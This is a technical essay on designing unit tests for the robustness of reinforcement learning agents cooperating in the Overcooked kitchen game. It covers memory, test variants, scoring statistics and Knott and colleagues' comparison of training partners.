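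A feedforward agent can also get stuck in a simulated kitchen. If it tries an action that has no effect, its view stays the same, and so do its action probabilities. Carroll and colleagues' behaviour clones got stuck this way, and the random-move rule that freed them also gave them a little memory.

Memory can therefore affect results in the state robustness category too, even though a fully informed agent wouldn't need it there. A recurrent agent may pass by trying something else after its first attempt fails, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent recognised the right response immediately should record the first attempt separately.

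Ghosh and colleagues identify an exception. An agent needs no memory if one policy is optimal in every environment that its training leaves possible. This resembles state robustness, but it may not be enough for the right response to be only "about the same" for every partner, because they also prove that a policy that is optimal in many of the possible environments, but not all, can do poorly overall.

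They also improved agents without giving them memory. They trained four memoryless policies on overlapping samples of game levels, with a penalty for disagreement. To combine the policies, they took the highest probability any of the four gave each action, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. After training on 200 levels, the combined policy did better than a standard method on the full range of levels in three of four games and about as well in the fourth. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is less reliable, because an agent should act more randomly only where it is less certain.

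### Choices for a feedforward agent

An evaluator can reasonably leave out the memory category for a feedforward agent when comparing training methods for the same network, since no method could teach the agent to distinguish identical observations. Leaving it out makes less sense when choosing an agent for people to use, because some of them will leave the keyboard and the evaluator wouldn't know how the agent performs when they do.

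Another option is to keep the feedforward agent as a baseline, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) does in Overcooked. The baseline's score on a memory test shows how well an agent can do without memory. If the feedforward agent passes 75 percent of the time, a recurrent agent's 80 percent pass rate is only weak evidence of memory.

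Even a large difference between the two agents may have a cause other than memory, because adding memory to a network can also change its number of parameters and make it harder to train. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, control for this by building each game in two versions, one that shows the full state and one that hides part of it. They compare agents with and without memory on the fully visible version, where any difference must come from something other than remembering hidden information. They then measure how much worse the agent with memory does when part of the state is hidden. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) similarly selects tasks in which better scores come from dealing with hidden information and not from other factors.

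The fully visible version of Overcooked could include a signal that shows whether the partner is away. An evaluator would train a second recurrent agent with this signal. If that agent also failed to take over from an idle partner, a lack of memory could not explain the failure.

A third choice is to add past frames or actions to the input. In the soup example, the partner's last action would show one pause, which raises the chance of an absent partner from 5 percent to only 8 percent. Four frames show three pauses, after which leaving the soup is still worth 16 points against 12, so even a perfectly trained agent with four frames should always leave it. The agent needs six frames to see five pauses, one from before the first pause and one from after each.

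Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, give a general method for matching a test to an agent. An agent's context length K is the number of steps it can process at once. The correlation horizon ξ measures how far back the relevant event lies:

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

Here t_e is the step when the event begins, Δt is its duration, and t_r is the step when the agent needs the information. If a sign flashes at step 10 and the agent needs it at step 15, ξ = 15 − 10 − 0 + 1 = 6. An agent with K = 6 still has the sign in its input at step 15, but an agent with K = 4 has to carry the information forward in some other way.

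Feedforward and recurrent networks both have K = 1, but a recurrent network's hidden state can carry information over a longer effective context. To test whether it does, the evaluator needs ξ greater than K but no greater than the effective context. To test only whether an agent uses the frames in its input, the evaluator needs ξ no greater than K.

The formula works better for a sign that appears and vanishes than for an idle partner. The partner is still idle when the agent decides, so measuring from the end of the event gives ξ = 1, even if the agent needs to know about the previous five steps. Cherepanov and colleagues treat a task as requiring no memory if all its horizons are 1. For an idle partner, an evaluator should instead count back to the earliest frame the agent needs.

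Mixing different time lags in one test can hide the limit of an agent's memory. Cherepanov and colleagues tested an agent that saw a cue at the start of a corridor and needed it at the far end. When the lag varied between 7 and 22 steps, the agent often succeeded with a context of either 22 or 14 steps. When they fixed the lag at 22 steps, it failed with the 14-step context. A kitchen test should likewise report a separate score for each length of time the partner has been idle.

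As Wang and colleagues note, extra frames do not work if the history the agent needs grows with the length of the game. Another option is to give the network a count of the steps since the partner last acted. This would be enough in the soup example, but the programmer would have decided in advance what the agent should remember. A good score would then reflect the programmer's choice as well as the agent's training.

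### Tests that begin in the middle of a game

A test designer can fully specify a mid-game situation for a feedforward agent by setting up the kitchen, because the network's only input is the current observation. A recurrent network also has a hidden state. If the evaluator resets that state at the start of the test, the agent sees a game in progress but has no memory of it. This combination doesn't occur in ordinary training, where the hidden state is reset only at the start of a game.

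A recurrent agent can therefore fail a state robustness test either because the kitchen is unfamiliar or because it does not match the hidden state. These causes are hard to separate in "diverse starts", a training method in which Knott and colleagues began each game from a state sampled from recorded human games. If they also reset the hidden state each time, the agent practised both with unfamiliar kitchens and with starting mid-game, so either could explain an improvement on the tests.

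Research on language models suggests that the hidden state can cause failures by itself. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied recurrent models that perform badly on texts longer than those in training. They attribute this to hidden states that the models did not encounter in training, where every text began from a hidden state of zeros. They trained the models for 500 more steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, starting each text with the hidden state left over from a different one. Models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) could then handle 128,000. *LongSSM* (2024) found a similar but weaker benefit from starting with earlier hidden states.

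These models predict text and do not choose actions in a game. They also failed because they ran for too long, whereas a mid-game test begins with too little history. Still, the results show that a recurrent network can perform badly on ordinary input when its hidden state is unfamiliar.

The remedy is a lead-in, a stretch of play before the test that lets the hidden state develop and gives the agent time to learn about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a partner's working speed from an agent's hidden state. At the first step, the classifiers did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they became more accurate as the game went on. Knott and colleagues' idle-partner test provides some of this history itself, because the partner stands still while the test runs. A paired test needs a lead-in before the agent responds, because the lead-in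 is where the two histories differ.

The designer also has to decide who controls the agent during the lead-in. If the agent acts freely, it may never reach the intended situation. If a script chooses its actions, the final views can match exactly, but the agent goes through a game it would not have played. One compromise is to script only the partner, save many games, and start the test from moments when the required situation arises naturally. This works best for common situations but poorly for the rare ones that unit tests are meant to cover.

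A strange lead-in can itself cause problems. Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant past observations influence the reward estimates of agents with memory, even in games where the current view contains everything they need. They also showed that unfamiliar observations can contaminate a recurrent network's hidden state and disturb its actions long afterwards. A feedforward agent's choices return to normal as soon as its view does. An evaluator can check for contamination by following the same lead-in with an ordinary situation that the agent normally handles well. If the agent fails there too, the lead-in is probably responsible.

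## Writing tests by hand for each category

Knott and colleagues first list awkward situations for each category, then turn each one into an exact arrangement of the kitchen with a correct response and a time limit. Finally, they watch and play with trained agents to find situations missing from the list. Much of the work is choosing arrangements where only one response is right.

### From a situation to a test

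The first step is brainstorming. For states, Knott and colleagues thought of kitchens with cooked but undelivered soups, kitchens with many objects on the counters, and agents holding something useless. For partners, they thought of an expert, a beginner, someone who likes to deliver soups, and someone who has stopped playing for a while. The expert and the beginner do not appear among the final situations, probably because neither calls for a particular action at a particular moment.

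In the second step, the test writer chooses each cook's position and what it holds, the contents of the counters and pots, the partner's behavior, the success condition and the time limit. The right response should be obvious to a human who has enough time to plan. Knott and colleagues aimed for one or two of these setups per situation.

The test writer also has to rule out other defensible responses. Suppose the agent needs an onion and there is one on the counter. If the onion dispenser is about as close, an agent could reasonably go there instead, but it would fail a test that requires it to take the onion from the counter. *Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023), a master's thesis that adapted the tests to two other kitchens, deals with this by putting the counter object much closer than the dispenser.

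Another of Ruhdorfer's tests starts with the agent holding an onion while two finished soups wait in the pots. The team needs two dishes, so the agent should put the onion down even if the partner is about to fetch a dish. If only one soup were waiting, the right response would depend on what the partner was going to do.

In the third step, Knott and colleagues trained agents by several methods, watched some of their games and played several games with them. While playing, they steered the game into unusual states and behaved in ways a person rarely would. They then wrote tests for the new situations these games suggested.

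They developed the method on kitchens from the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, so it might have suited only those kitchens. To reduce this risk, they designed four new ones and wrote a new set of tests for them:

- **Bottleneck** has a narrow corridor that the cooks use often, and only one can pass through at a time.
- **Room** is a large open space where play is fairly easy.
- **Center Objects** has an efficient route through the middle that usually has space for only one cook.
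- **Center Pots** makes the pots easy to reach, but the cooks have to find their way around them to get to everything else.

### The ten situations

The final list has five situations for states, three for partners and two for memory.

| Category | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
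| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and keep playing as normal |
| State | There is an unlikely number of objects on the counters | Play as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both cooks hold the same kind of object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down on a counter |
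| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's work |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's work |

The state tests check for different weaknesses. An agent that ignores everything on the counters could pass the test with too many objects, but it would leave the finished soup behind. An agent that picks up every object it passes could collect the soup but fail the test with too many objects. Both could get the same average for the category, so an evaluator who wants to know what to fix needs the score for each situation.

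The test also has to turn "play as normal" into something a program can check. In Ruhdorfer's version, the agent holds an onion, a pot needs one, and there are onions all over the counters. The thesis also includes a test where the agent holds an onion that a pot needs, but there are no extra onions. If an agent passes that test but fails the cluttered one from an otherwise matching position, the clutter probably caused the failure. If it fails both, it has a more basic problem.

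The three partner tests involve a conflict over a place or a job. When the partner blocks a dispenser, the agent could wait, which might be quicker if the partner is about to leave. But if a suitable object is within easy reach on a counter, taking it is sensible with almost any partner. The blocked-dispenser test's category is therefore debatable, and Ruhdorfer lists both it and the duplicate objects as state tests.

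These labels affect the category scores. Ruhdorfer lists no usable partner test for Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where the cooks never interact directly, but still reports partner scores for it. Ruhdorfer may have counted the duplicate-object test as a partner test in those scores, as Knott and colleagues do. A reader comparing category scores from two papers should first check which tests each category contains.

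In the memory tests, the agent's task depends on what its partner is holding. Ruhdorfer has separate tests for a partner holding nothing useful, a dish or onion that the team could use now, and a finished soup. If a motionless partner is holding the dish that a soup needs, the agent must fetch another. If the partner is holding a finished soup, the agent cannot reach it and should start a new one. A partner that acts at random might put its object down, and the agent could then use it.

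### One test from each category

**State robustness.** In the test where the partner already holds a dish and the agent should fetch an onion, the agent passes if it picks up an onion and puts it in the pot within the time limit. The partner's script should matter little here. In some of Ruhdorfer's state tests, the partner stands still.

Emptying the partner's hands makes the right response ambiguous, but the partner's history could show which response is right. If the partner had fetched the dish for every earlier soup, an agent that remembered this should fetch the onion. This would make it a test of agent robustness with memory.

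In a test of **agent robustness**, the partner insists on delivering its soup, and the agent starts on the shortest path to the serving area. The agent passes if it moves out of the way in time.

The planner that Knott and colleagues designed can act as this partner. Its compliance setting is the probability that it takes an avoiding action when the cooks bump into each other. Ruhdorfer used a greedy version as the partner in many tests. This version has a compliance of zero and ignores the other cook when it plans a route.

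If the agent also needed an onion from a dispenser off to one side, it should leave the path regardless of its partner, and the test would measure state robustness instead. To make it a memory test, the author could use two types of partner, one that always gives way and one that never does, and make stepping aside lower the agent's reward. The agent would then need to remember what happened when they met earlier.

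**Agent robustness with memory.** A soup is ready, and the partner is in the best position to collect it but stays still at every step. The agent passes if it collects and delivers the soup itself within the time limit.

A visible sign that the partner was away would make this an ordinary agent robustness test, because the agent could detect the absence from a single observation. Moving the agent beside the soup and the partner to the far side of the kitchen would make it a state test, because the agent should then deliver the soup even if the partner was active.

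Small changes in position can therefore move a test into another category by accident. Anyone who writes several versions of the idle-partner test has to check that the partner is still the natural choice for the job in each one. Otherwise, agents will pass some versions without noticing that the partner is idle.

### Variants, runs and scores

An ordinary software test suite usually has only one or two tests for each situation, but a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter, such as which counter a dish is on. Knott and colleagues therefore wrote several variants of each situation, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places. Ruhdorfer used 54 variants in one kitchen and 58 in the other, with 2 to 12 for each usable test.

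A rollout is one run of a test, from its starting arrangement until the agent succeeds or time runs out. Knott and colleagues ran 50 rollouts and used the proportion of successes as the score. Results can differ between rollouts because the starting positions vary, the agent may choose its actions at random, and some partners do too.

If the agent's true pass rate is p and the n rollouts are independent, the standard error of the score is

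SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate of 60 percent over 50 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval extends two standard errors on each side, so a measured score of 60 percent is compatible with true rates from about 46 to 74 percent.

This calculation treats every rollout as new evidence. But if an agent always succeeds from one starting position and always fails from another, repeating them adds nothing. Suppose an author draws some variants from the many possible ones and runs each variant m times. If ρ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same variant, the standard error becomes

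SE = √( p(1 − p) / n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

The table applies this to five variants with ten rollouts each, again with a pass rate of 60 percent.

| Correlation within a variant | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points |
| 0.3 | 13 points |
| 1 | 22 points |

If the correlation is 1, the 50 rollouts contain only as much information as five, so writing more variants helps more than repeating the same ones.

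The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs. Training involves chance, so two agents trained by the same method can behave differently, and testing one more often gives no information about the other. Knott and colleagues trained each type of agent five times with different random seeds and tested all five. Their error bars show the variation across the five agents, which makes them more useful than the 7-point figure for comparing training methods.

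Another source of error is that an agent acting at random can pass a test by luck, with a probability that depends on the time limit. Suppose an agent is blocking a path, has one free square to step into, and chooses at random among its six actions. Its chance of stepping into that square is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 percent, within four time steps and 84 percent within ten. If a delivery takes eight particular actions and the limit allows only eight, the same agent succeeds about once in 1.7 million attempts.

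In Ruhdorfer's results, an agent that acted at random passed 53 percent of the partner tests in the Many Orders kitchen but none of the state or memory tests. This is probably because many of the partner tests require the agent only to get out of the way, which it can do by wandering. A score of 60 percent on the partner tests would therefore show much less skill than the same score in the other categories. An evaluator can check for this problem by running a random agent with the same time limits.

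If the step limit is too short, the agent may choose the right task and take a sensible route but still fail because it is a step or two late. The evaluator can set the limit by counting the steps a competent player needs and adding a few. The evaluator can also record the step at which the agent succeeds, to see whether a slightly different limit would change the result.

Finally, a category average can hide a complete failure, just as average reward can. If the five state situations count equally, an agent that always passes four and never passes the fifth scores 80 percent, the same as an agent that passes each one 80 percent of the time. Averaging over variants instead gives more weight to situations that have more variants. In Asymmetric Advantages, Ruhdorfer has eight variants with a soup on the counter and two with onions all over the counters, so the soup situation would count four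 times as much as the onion situation.

### Situations with no single right answer

Knott and colleagues had trouble arranging some situations so that there was one clearly correct response. They discarded these situations, which they describe as relatively rare, and found the remaining tests more than enough to evaluate the agents of the time. They expected that ambiguous situations might have to be added back as agents became more robust.

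Ambiguous situations were rare on the paper's list, but they may not be rare in a game. Every soup needs both onions and a dish, so two empty-handed cooks could face the choice between fetching an onion and fetching a dish several times in a game. Discarding such cases makes scoring simpler, but it removes some of the moments when the agent most needs to coordinate with its partner.

Knott and colleagues suggest listing a few reasonable responses and passing the agent if it gives any of them. In the example, the agent would pass if it fetched either an onion or a dish. This test would catch an agent that froze or walked in circles, but it could miss poor coordination. If each cook independently chose the onion or the dish with equal probability, they would fetch the same thing half the time, and the agent would still pass every test.

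One way to catch this is to have the partner move first. Once the partner is clearly heading for the dishes, the agent should fetch the onion, so the test has a single right answer again, but it no longer measures how the agent acts before the partner's choice is clear. Another way is to score the pair by whether both an onion and a dish arrive in time. This measures coordination more directly, but the agent can fail because of its partner's mistake. The tester would have to run the same test with several partners to tell whose mistake it was.

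Even the tests that stayed in the suite depend on someone's judgement of what is obvious. Knott and colleagues' planner passed most of them, which is evidence that the tests are possible to pass. But the same team designed the planner and wrote the answers, so both may reflect the same assumptions about good play. A more independent check would be to give the starting arrangements to experienced players and see whether they respond in the same way. Any test they disagreed about would belong with the ambiguous ones.

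### What the tests can miss

A test suite can cover only the situations its writers think of or come across, and even a small kitchen has an enormous number of possible situations. If there are 15 free counter squares and each can be empty or hold an onion, a dish or a soup, the counters alone have 4¹⁵ arrangements, or more than a billion. The positions of the cooks, the contents of the pots and the partner's behavior add many more possibilities. Most of these arrangements are unlikely or differ in ways that don't matter, but testing ten situations can't show that an agent handles all the rest.

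The list omits partners who adapt to the agent and partners who work well at first and then leave. A memory test in which the partner stands still from the start provides little evidence of how quickly an agent would notice that a good partner had left.

Watching trained agents helps to fill such gaps, but it biases the tests towards the failures of those particular agents. If researchers study ten agents trained by one method and only one trained by another, they will probably find more weaknesses of the first method and write more tests for them. The first method will then score lower even if both methods produce equally robust agents. Researchers can reduce this bias by spending equal time with agents from each method, or by finalising the tests before they train the agents they want to compare.

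Knott and colleagues accept that a test suite will never be final and propose adding tests for new failures as people find or imagine them. They argue that even a partial suite is a better test than average reward from ordinary games, where awkward situations come up only by chance.

They also say that a perfect score would not establish robustness. This is true even for a situation on the list, because an agent that fails in 5.8 percent of cases still has a 5 percent chance of passing all 50 of 50 independent rollouts (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the rollouts share only a few starting positions, a perfect score is even weaker evidence.

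If a hand-written test has a clear right response and a fair time limit, even a few failures prove that the agent can go wrong in that situation, but they do not show how much this matters in use. An agent that fails 40 percent of the time in a situation that arises once in 1,000 games will fail in one game out of 2,500. If the situation arises in every second game, the same agent will fail in one game out of five. The test score is 60 percent in both cases, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the harm also needs to know how often the situation occurs and how much harm each failure does.

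High scores become less informative once developers train on the tests. Because the suite is public, a developer could add its starting arrangements to an agent's training, and the agent might learn those without improving in similar ones. Keeping some variants private, or writing new ones for each evaluation, would make this easier to detect. Knott and colleagues expected that once agents regularly scored well, people would need to put more effort into designing better measures.

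### Reuse and automatic generation

Knott and colleagues released their tests as code that others can reuse and extend, but a test written for one kitchen may not work in another. Ruhdorfer had to adapt the tests to Asymmetric Advantages and Many Orders, and could not use the blocked-dispenser test in either, because the agent can go to another dispenser nearby in Many Orders and the partner can't get in the agent's way in Asymmetric Advantages. The path-blocking test works in Many Orders but not in Asymmetric Advantages. Average scores for different kitchens may therefore come from different sets of problems.

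Automatic generation could reduce this work. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* is a software environment for unsupervised environment design, in which a program generates an agent's training environments. It also includes held-out populations of partners for evaluation. Automatic generation can expose agents to far more kitchens than a person could draw, but each kitchen also needs a defined correct response before it can serve as a unit test.

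Programmers can often test ordinary software by generating inputs and looking for crashes, or by comparing the output with that of an older version known to work. Knott and colleagues point out that automatically generated tests find many faults in conventional programs. But an agent's poor choice in a kitchen does not cause a crash, and there may be no reliable older agent to compare it with.

A program could instead search for situations where the agent earns little reward. But if the program fully controlled the partner, it would quickly find that the partner can prevent every delivery by standing in front of the serving area. No agent could do well in that situation, so Knott and colleagues considered this kind of search too unrestricted for a cooperative game.

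Their planner can choose a task from any state, so it might supply the correct responses. A program could generate thousands of arrangements and pick out those where the agent and the planner choose differently. A person would still have to decide which of them was right, because the planner failed about one in seven of the hand-written state tests and has no memory of what its partner did earlier.

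## What the hand-written tests found

In early 2021, Knott and colleagues used their tests to compare several ways of training more robust agents. They also measured each agent's validation reward to find out whether the tests added any information. In several comparisons, the test scores and the reward ranked the agents differently.

### Agents and training partners

Knott and colleagues trained recurrent agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. Each agent trained in one of the four new kitchens until its reward had not improved for 5 million time steps. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds.

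The researchers measured validation reward by pairing each agent with 20 held-out partners, ten clones and ten planners. The clones had learned from a separate half of the recorded human games. The researchers chose the planners' settings by hand to vary their behaviour.

They varied the training in three ways. One was the type of partner, either a clone or a Theory of Mind agent. The Theory of Mind agent is the hand-designed planner from the earlier sections. At each time step, it lists the open tasks, such as delivering a soup, chooses one and takes a step towards it. Its settings control how many tasks ahead it plans, whether it takes its partner into account, and how often it pauses or takes an inefficient route. Because it plans from the current state, it acts sensibly even in states that no human game reached.

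Another was the number of partners. An agent trained either with a single partner or with one drawn at random from a population for each game. The last was the starting state. With diverse starts, each training game began from a state in a recorded human game.

The researchers expected diverse starting states and planning partners to help with unfamiliar states, and populations to help mainly with unfamiliar partners. They also expected a mixture of clones and planners to do better than either alone.

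### Scores of the planners and clones

Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the human models. The table shows the percentage of runs passed, averaged over the four kitchens. The reward column is blank for the most capable planner because they don't report a figure for it.

| Policy | State robustness | Agent robustness | Agent robustness with memory | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
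| Planner with its most capable settings | 86 | 95 | 75 | |
| Planner fitted to human games | 81 | 74 | 53 | 77.7 |
| Best clone for each kitchen | 21 | 45 | 29 | 71.8 |

None of the trained reinforcement learning agents scored above 65 percent. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, later said on the podcast TalkRL that the better agents scored "maybe 70%", but that he did not remember the exact numbers. The paper shows most of the trained agents' scores only as bars in charts, so the comparisons below give the direction of each effect but not its size.

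The fitted planner and the clones differ by 60 percentage points on the state tests but by only 5.9 points of validation reward, which is less than a third of a soup per game. An evaluator who looked only at reward would think they were nearly equal. The clones probably earn most of their reward in ordinary situations similar to their recordings and fail when a test puts them in unfamiliar ones.

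The clones' 45 percent score on agent robustness may reflect little skill, since a random agent passed 53 percent of Ruhdorfer's partner tests, although those tests used a different kitchen.

Fitting the planner to human games lowered its state score by 5 points and its two partner test scores by 21 and 22. The fitted planners paused on about 60 percent of steps, so they took roughly 2.5 times as long (1/0.4) to do anything. If the time limits had been tight, the state score would probably have fallen much further. Settings other than pausing may explain more of the loss on the partner tests. For example, a less compliant planner is slower to move out of its partner's way.

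### Diverse starts

Diverse starts might not have helped. Knott and colleagues recognised that the method could make agents robust to the wrong states, since people may reach different states with an artificial partner than with each other.

Averaged over the four kitchens, diverse starts raised test scores in all but one combination of test category and training partner, but validation reward stayed level or fell. A researcher choosing methods by validation reward would have seen no reason to use diverse starts, and in some cases a reason to avoid them.

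The full paper and the conference extended abstract by Knott and colleagues describe the result differently. The full paper reports that the notable gains were in state robustness and agent robustness, and that reward fell for agents trained with planners. The extended abstract reports the gains in state robustness and agent robustness with memory, and that reward fell for agents trained with populations of 20. The table compares the two accounts of the reward.

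| Training partner | Full paper | Extended abstract |
|---|---|---|
| One clone | Level | Level |
| 20 clones | Level | Fell |
| One planner | Fell | Level |
| 20 planners | Fell | Fell |

Both accounts support the finding that state robustness improved and reward fell with 20 planners. The other claims are less certain. The differences may come from how the researchers summarised small changes in the charts.

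The lower reward from training with diverse starts suggests a limit on learning, since a policy that is best from every starting state is also best from the usual one. The same network had to handle more situations, and fewer of its training games began the usual way. Knott and colleagues compare the result to image classification, where models that are more robust to adversarial examples (images altered to cause errors) can be less accurate on ordinary images.

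The benefit of diverse starts also depended on the kitchen. In Center Pots, they lowered the agent robustness score of agents trained with the planner. A designer who relied on the average result could therefore have made an agent for a similar kitchen worse.

### One planner or one clone

Without diverse starts, agents trained with a single planner did better on the state tests than agents trained with a single clone, though the two groups had almost the same validation reward. On the other tests, the planner-trained agents did about as well or worse. Knott and colleagues concluded that the planner helped agents act reasonably in more states but made them less capable in typical ones.

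The planner's advantage on the state tests disappeared with diverse starts. The researchers guessed that using both adds nothing because an agent already learns from diverse starts whatever a planned partner would teach it.

The results for individual kitchens do not fit this guess well. With diverse starts, agents trained with the planner were still slightly more robust to states in Center Objects and Room than agents trained with a clone, but less robust in Bottleneck. The average shows no difference partly because these effects cancel out. The way the planner moves may suit open kitchens better than a narrow corridor, but the experiment did not test this.

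### Populations of partners

Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test scores and the validation reward, but training with 20 planners instead of one usually made no difference or made both worse. The difference surprised Knott and colleagues, who could not confidently explain it.

The researchers suggested that the planners were so diverse that an agent might be unable to learn a good response to all of them at once. The clones in a population all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, whereas the planners could differ in how they planned, paused and gave way. The researchers thought a larger network and longer training might solve the problem.

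To investigate, the researchers trained agents separately with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit, one of the original kitchens. The agents' scores and rewards varied widely, which they took as support for their explanation. However, this variation shows only that some planners are better training partners than others, not that combining them makes learning harder.

Another explanation is that the single planner was a better choice than most of the population. When Knott and colleagues trained with only one planner, they used the one that best fitted the human games. When they sampled a population of fitted planners, its members were too alike, so they changed the settings by hand to increase the variety. Going from one planner to 20 therefore changed both the number of partners and how closely each matched human play.

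A similar change happened with the clones, since the single clone was the best performer of 20. But the clones were close copies of one another, so adding the weaker ones probably did little harm. A fairer comparison would be to train one agent with each member of a population and compare their average result with that of an agent trained with the whole population. If the agent trained with the whole population still did worse, the mixture itself would be the likely cause.

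Two other results bear on the idea that there was too much diversity:

- **Random settings.** Planners with randomly chosen settings were better training partners than planners whose settings the researchers had picked for variety. This fits the explanation if the hand-picked planners really did behave more diversely, but the paper gives no measurement of that. In Bottleneck, the hand-picked planners produced clearly better validation reward and memory scores.
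- **Larger populations.** On average, every score rose slowly as the researchers increased the number of planners, up to 500. This counts against a simple version of the explanation. However, adding planners within the same range of settings may fill gaps between types without making the extremes any further apart.

A direct measure of behaviour would help separate these possibilities. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses one called expected action variation, which estimates how much the policies in a population differ. The study found that population size and variation in agents' training settings can both affect this measure. Knott and colleagues could have compared populations of equal size and used such a measure to check whether scores fell as behaviour became more varied.

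Later work gives some indirect support to the idea that variety can make learning too hard. Zhang and colleagues report that standard models did not perform well in an earlier attempt to vary partners and kitchens together. They also trained their network to predict the next state, and their agents scored clearly lower without this task. But their agents also faced changing kitchens, so the result does not explain why 20 planners were worse than one in a fixed kitchen.

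### The mixed population

A population of 10 clones and 10 planners produced about the same test scores as a population of 20 clones, but a significantly higher validation reward. Knott and colleagues suggest this is likely because the validation partners were also half clones and half planners.

If w is the share of clones among the validation partners, the reward is

V = w × (average reward with clones) + (1 − w) × (average reward with planners)

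In a made-up example, an agent trained only with clones earns 80 points with new clones and 60 with planners, while one trained with both earns 78 with either. If new clones and planners count equally (w = 0.5), the agents average 70 and 78. If only new clones count (w = 1), they average 80 and 78, and the order reverses. The ranking depends on the evaluator's choice of partners, and either mix may not match the people who will use the agent.

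The whole improvement also came from one kitchen, Bottleneck. The average over four kitchens rose by 5 points, so the reward in Bottleneck must have risen by 20 points, or one soup per game.

The extended abstract calls the mixed population the most robust, but the full paper's claims are more cautious. The mixed population did slightly better than 20 clones on agent robustness and slightly worse on agent robustness with memory, and the researchers found no clear reason for either difference. They say their best results came from the mixture, but treat their conclusions about individual training methods as preliminary.

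### What a disagreement between the measures means

Knott and colleagues' main hypothesis was that the tests and the validation reward would often disagree. They summarise the result on their poster by saying that robustness and reward "can be relatively uncorrelated".

To be useful, the tests must measure something that matters as well as disagree with the reward, because random scores would disagree with it too. The paper's best evidence that they do is that the capable planner, which the researchers expected to be robust by design, scored far higher than the trained agents. The tests can therefore distinguish a policy that plans sensibly from one that does not. The experiment does not show whether agents with higher test scores fail less often with real users.

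The hypothesis was also easy to support. Clone populations raised both measures, and Knott and colleagues attributed this to a change in general ability, which they said should sometimes be expected. If the two measures can either agree or disagree under the hypothesis, only agreement in nearly every comparison would have counted strongly against it. A sharper prediction would have named in advance which training methods should change one measure and not the other. The prediction about diverse starts and state robustness came closest to this, and the results supported it.

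In experiments that Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, the performance of image classifiers varied more between seeds on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. The standard deviation was 0.001 on ordinary images and between 0.002 and 0.024 on corrupted ones, though Shah noted that even 0.024 was not huge. If agents show the same pattern, comparing them on test scores will take more seeds than comparing them equally precisely on validation reward.

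Suppose test scores for one method in one kitchen vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two methods with five seeds each is

10 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 6.3 points

With so few seeds, a rough 95 percent interval extends about 15 points either side of the measured difference. Averaging over four kitchens uses 20 agents per method and reduces this to about 6 points. Some of the exceptions in individual kitchens could therefore be due to chance, especially since the researchers compared many combinations. The averages are more precise, but they describe only these four kitchens.

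### The planner's score on the memory tests

The capable planner has almost no memory, yet it scored 75 percent on the memory tests, higher than every recurrent agent. Knott and colleagues took its high scores in all three categories as a sign that the tests capture "reasonable behavior" in a wide range of situations. Its memory score could also mean that the tests do not isolate memory.

The planner's design explains how it could pass. When it takes its partner into account, it checks whether the partner is carrying a useful object and, if not, whether there is one in the half of the kitchen the partner is facing. If it finds one either way, it assumes the partner will do the related task and removes that task from its own list. Otherwise, the planner can still choose the task.

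If an idle partner is facing a wall, with its back to a finished soup, the planner sees no sign that the partner will collect the soup and can do so itself at once. If the partner is facing the soup, the planner may keep leaving it for the partner, even after a minute. The result then depends on which way the partner happens to face, not on how long it has been still. A partner that acts at random keeps changing direction, so the planner is likely to get a chance to do the task eventually.

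The planner moves randomly when it is stuck, which could also break a stalemate. Knott and colleagues did not expect this rule to help much, and they could check by running the tests with it switched off.

Among the other human models, the fitted planner has no more memory than the capable one, but it scored 53 percent. The clones, which choose their actions from the current state, scored 29 percent. Policies with almost no memory therefore range from 29 to 75 percent, so abilities other than memory can change the score by at least 46 points. A recurrent agent's score within that range does not show whether it remembers anything.

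The two readings are compatible because they concern different uses of the score. A designer who wants an agent to keep the kitchen working after its partner leaves can reasonably prefer the planner to the recurrent agents. The same ranking cannot be used to determine which agent can recognise an absent partner, since it puts a policy with almost no memory first.

Mon-Williams and colleagues consider "collaborative pressure" critical for any test of whether agents learn to model their partners. A test has this pressure when the best policy depends on the partner's hidden traits. The 2021 memory tests have it only weakly, because the correct response is the same in all of them.

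This also makes the extended abstract's claim about diverse starts ambiguous. If diverse starts raised the memory scores, the agents may have become better at recognising idle partners. But they may just as easily have become better at finding and finishing open tasks from unusual positions, which would raise the scores without any improvement in memory.

### One game, four kitchens

The firmest result is that every recurrent agent in the study failed a substantial share of situations that its designers considered easy, while a hand-designed planner passed most of them. The study therefore shows that PPO agents of this kind, trained for a single kitchen, could earn reward in ordinary games and still have serious weaknesses.

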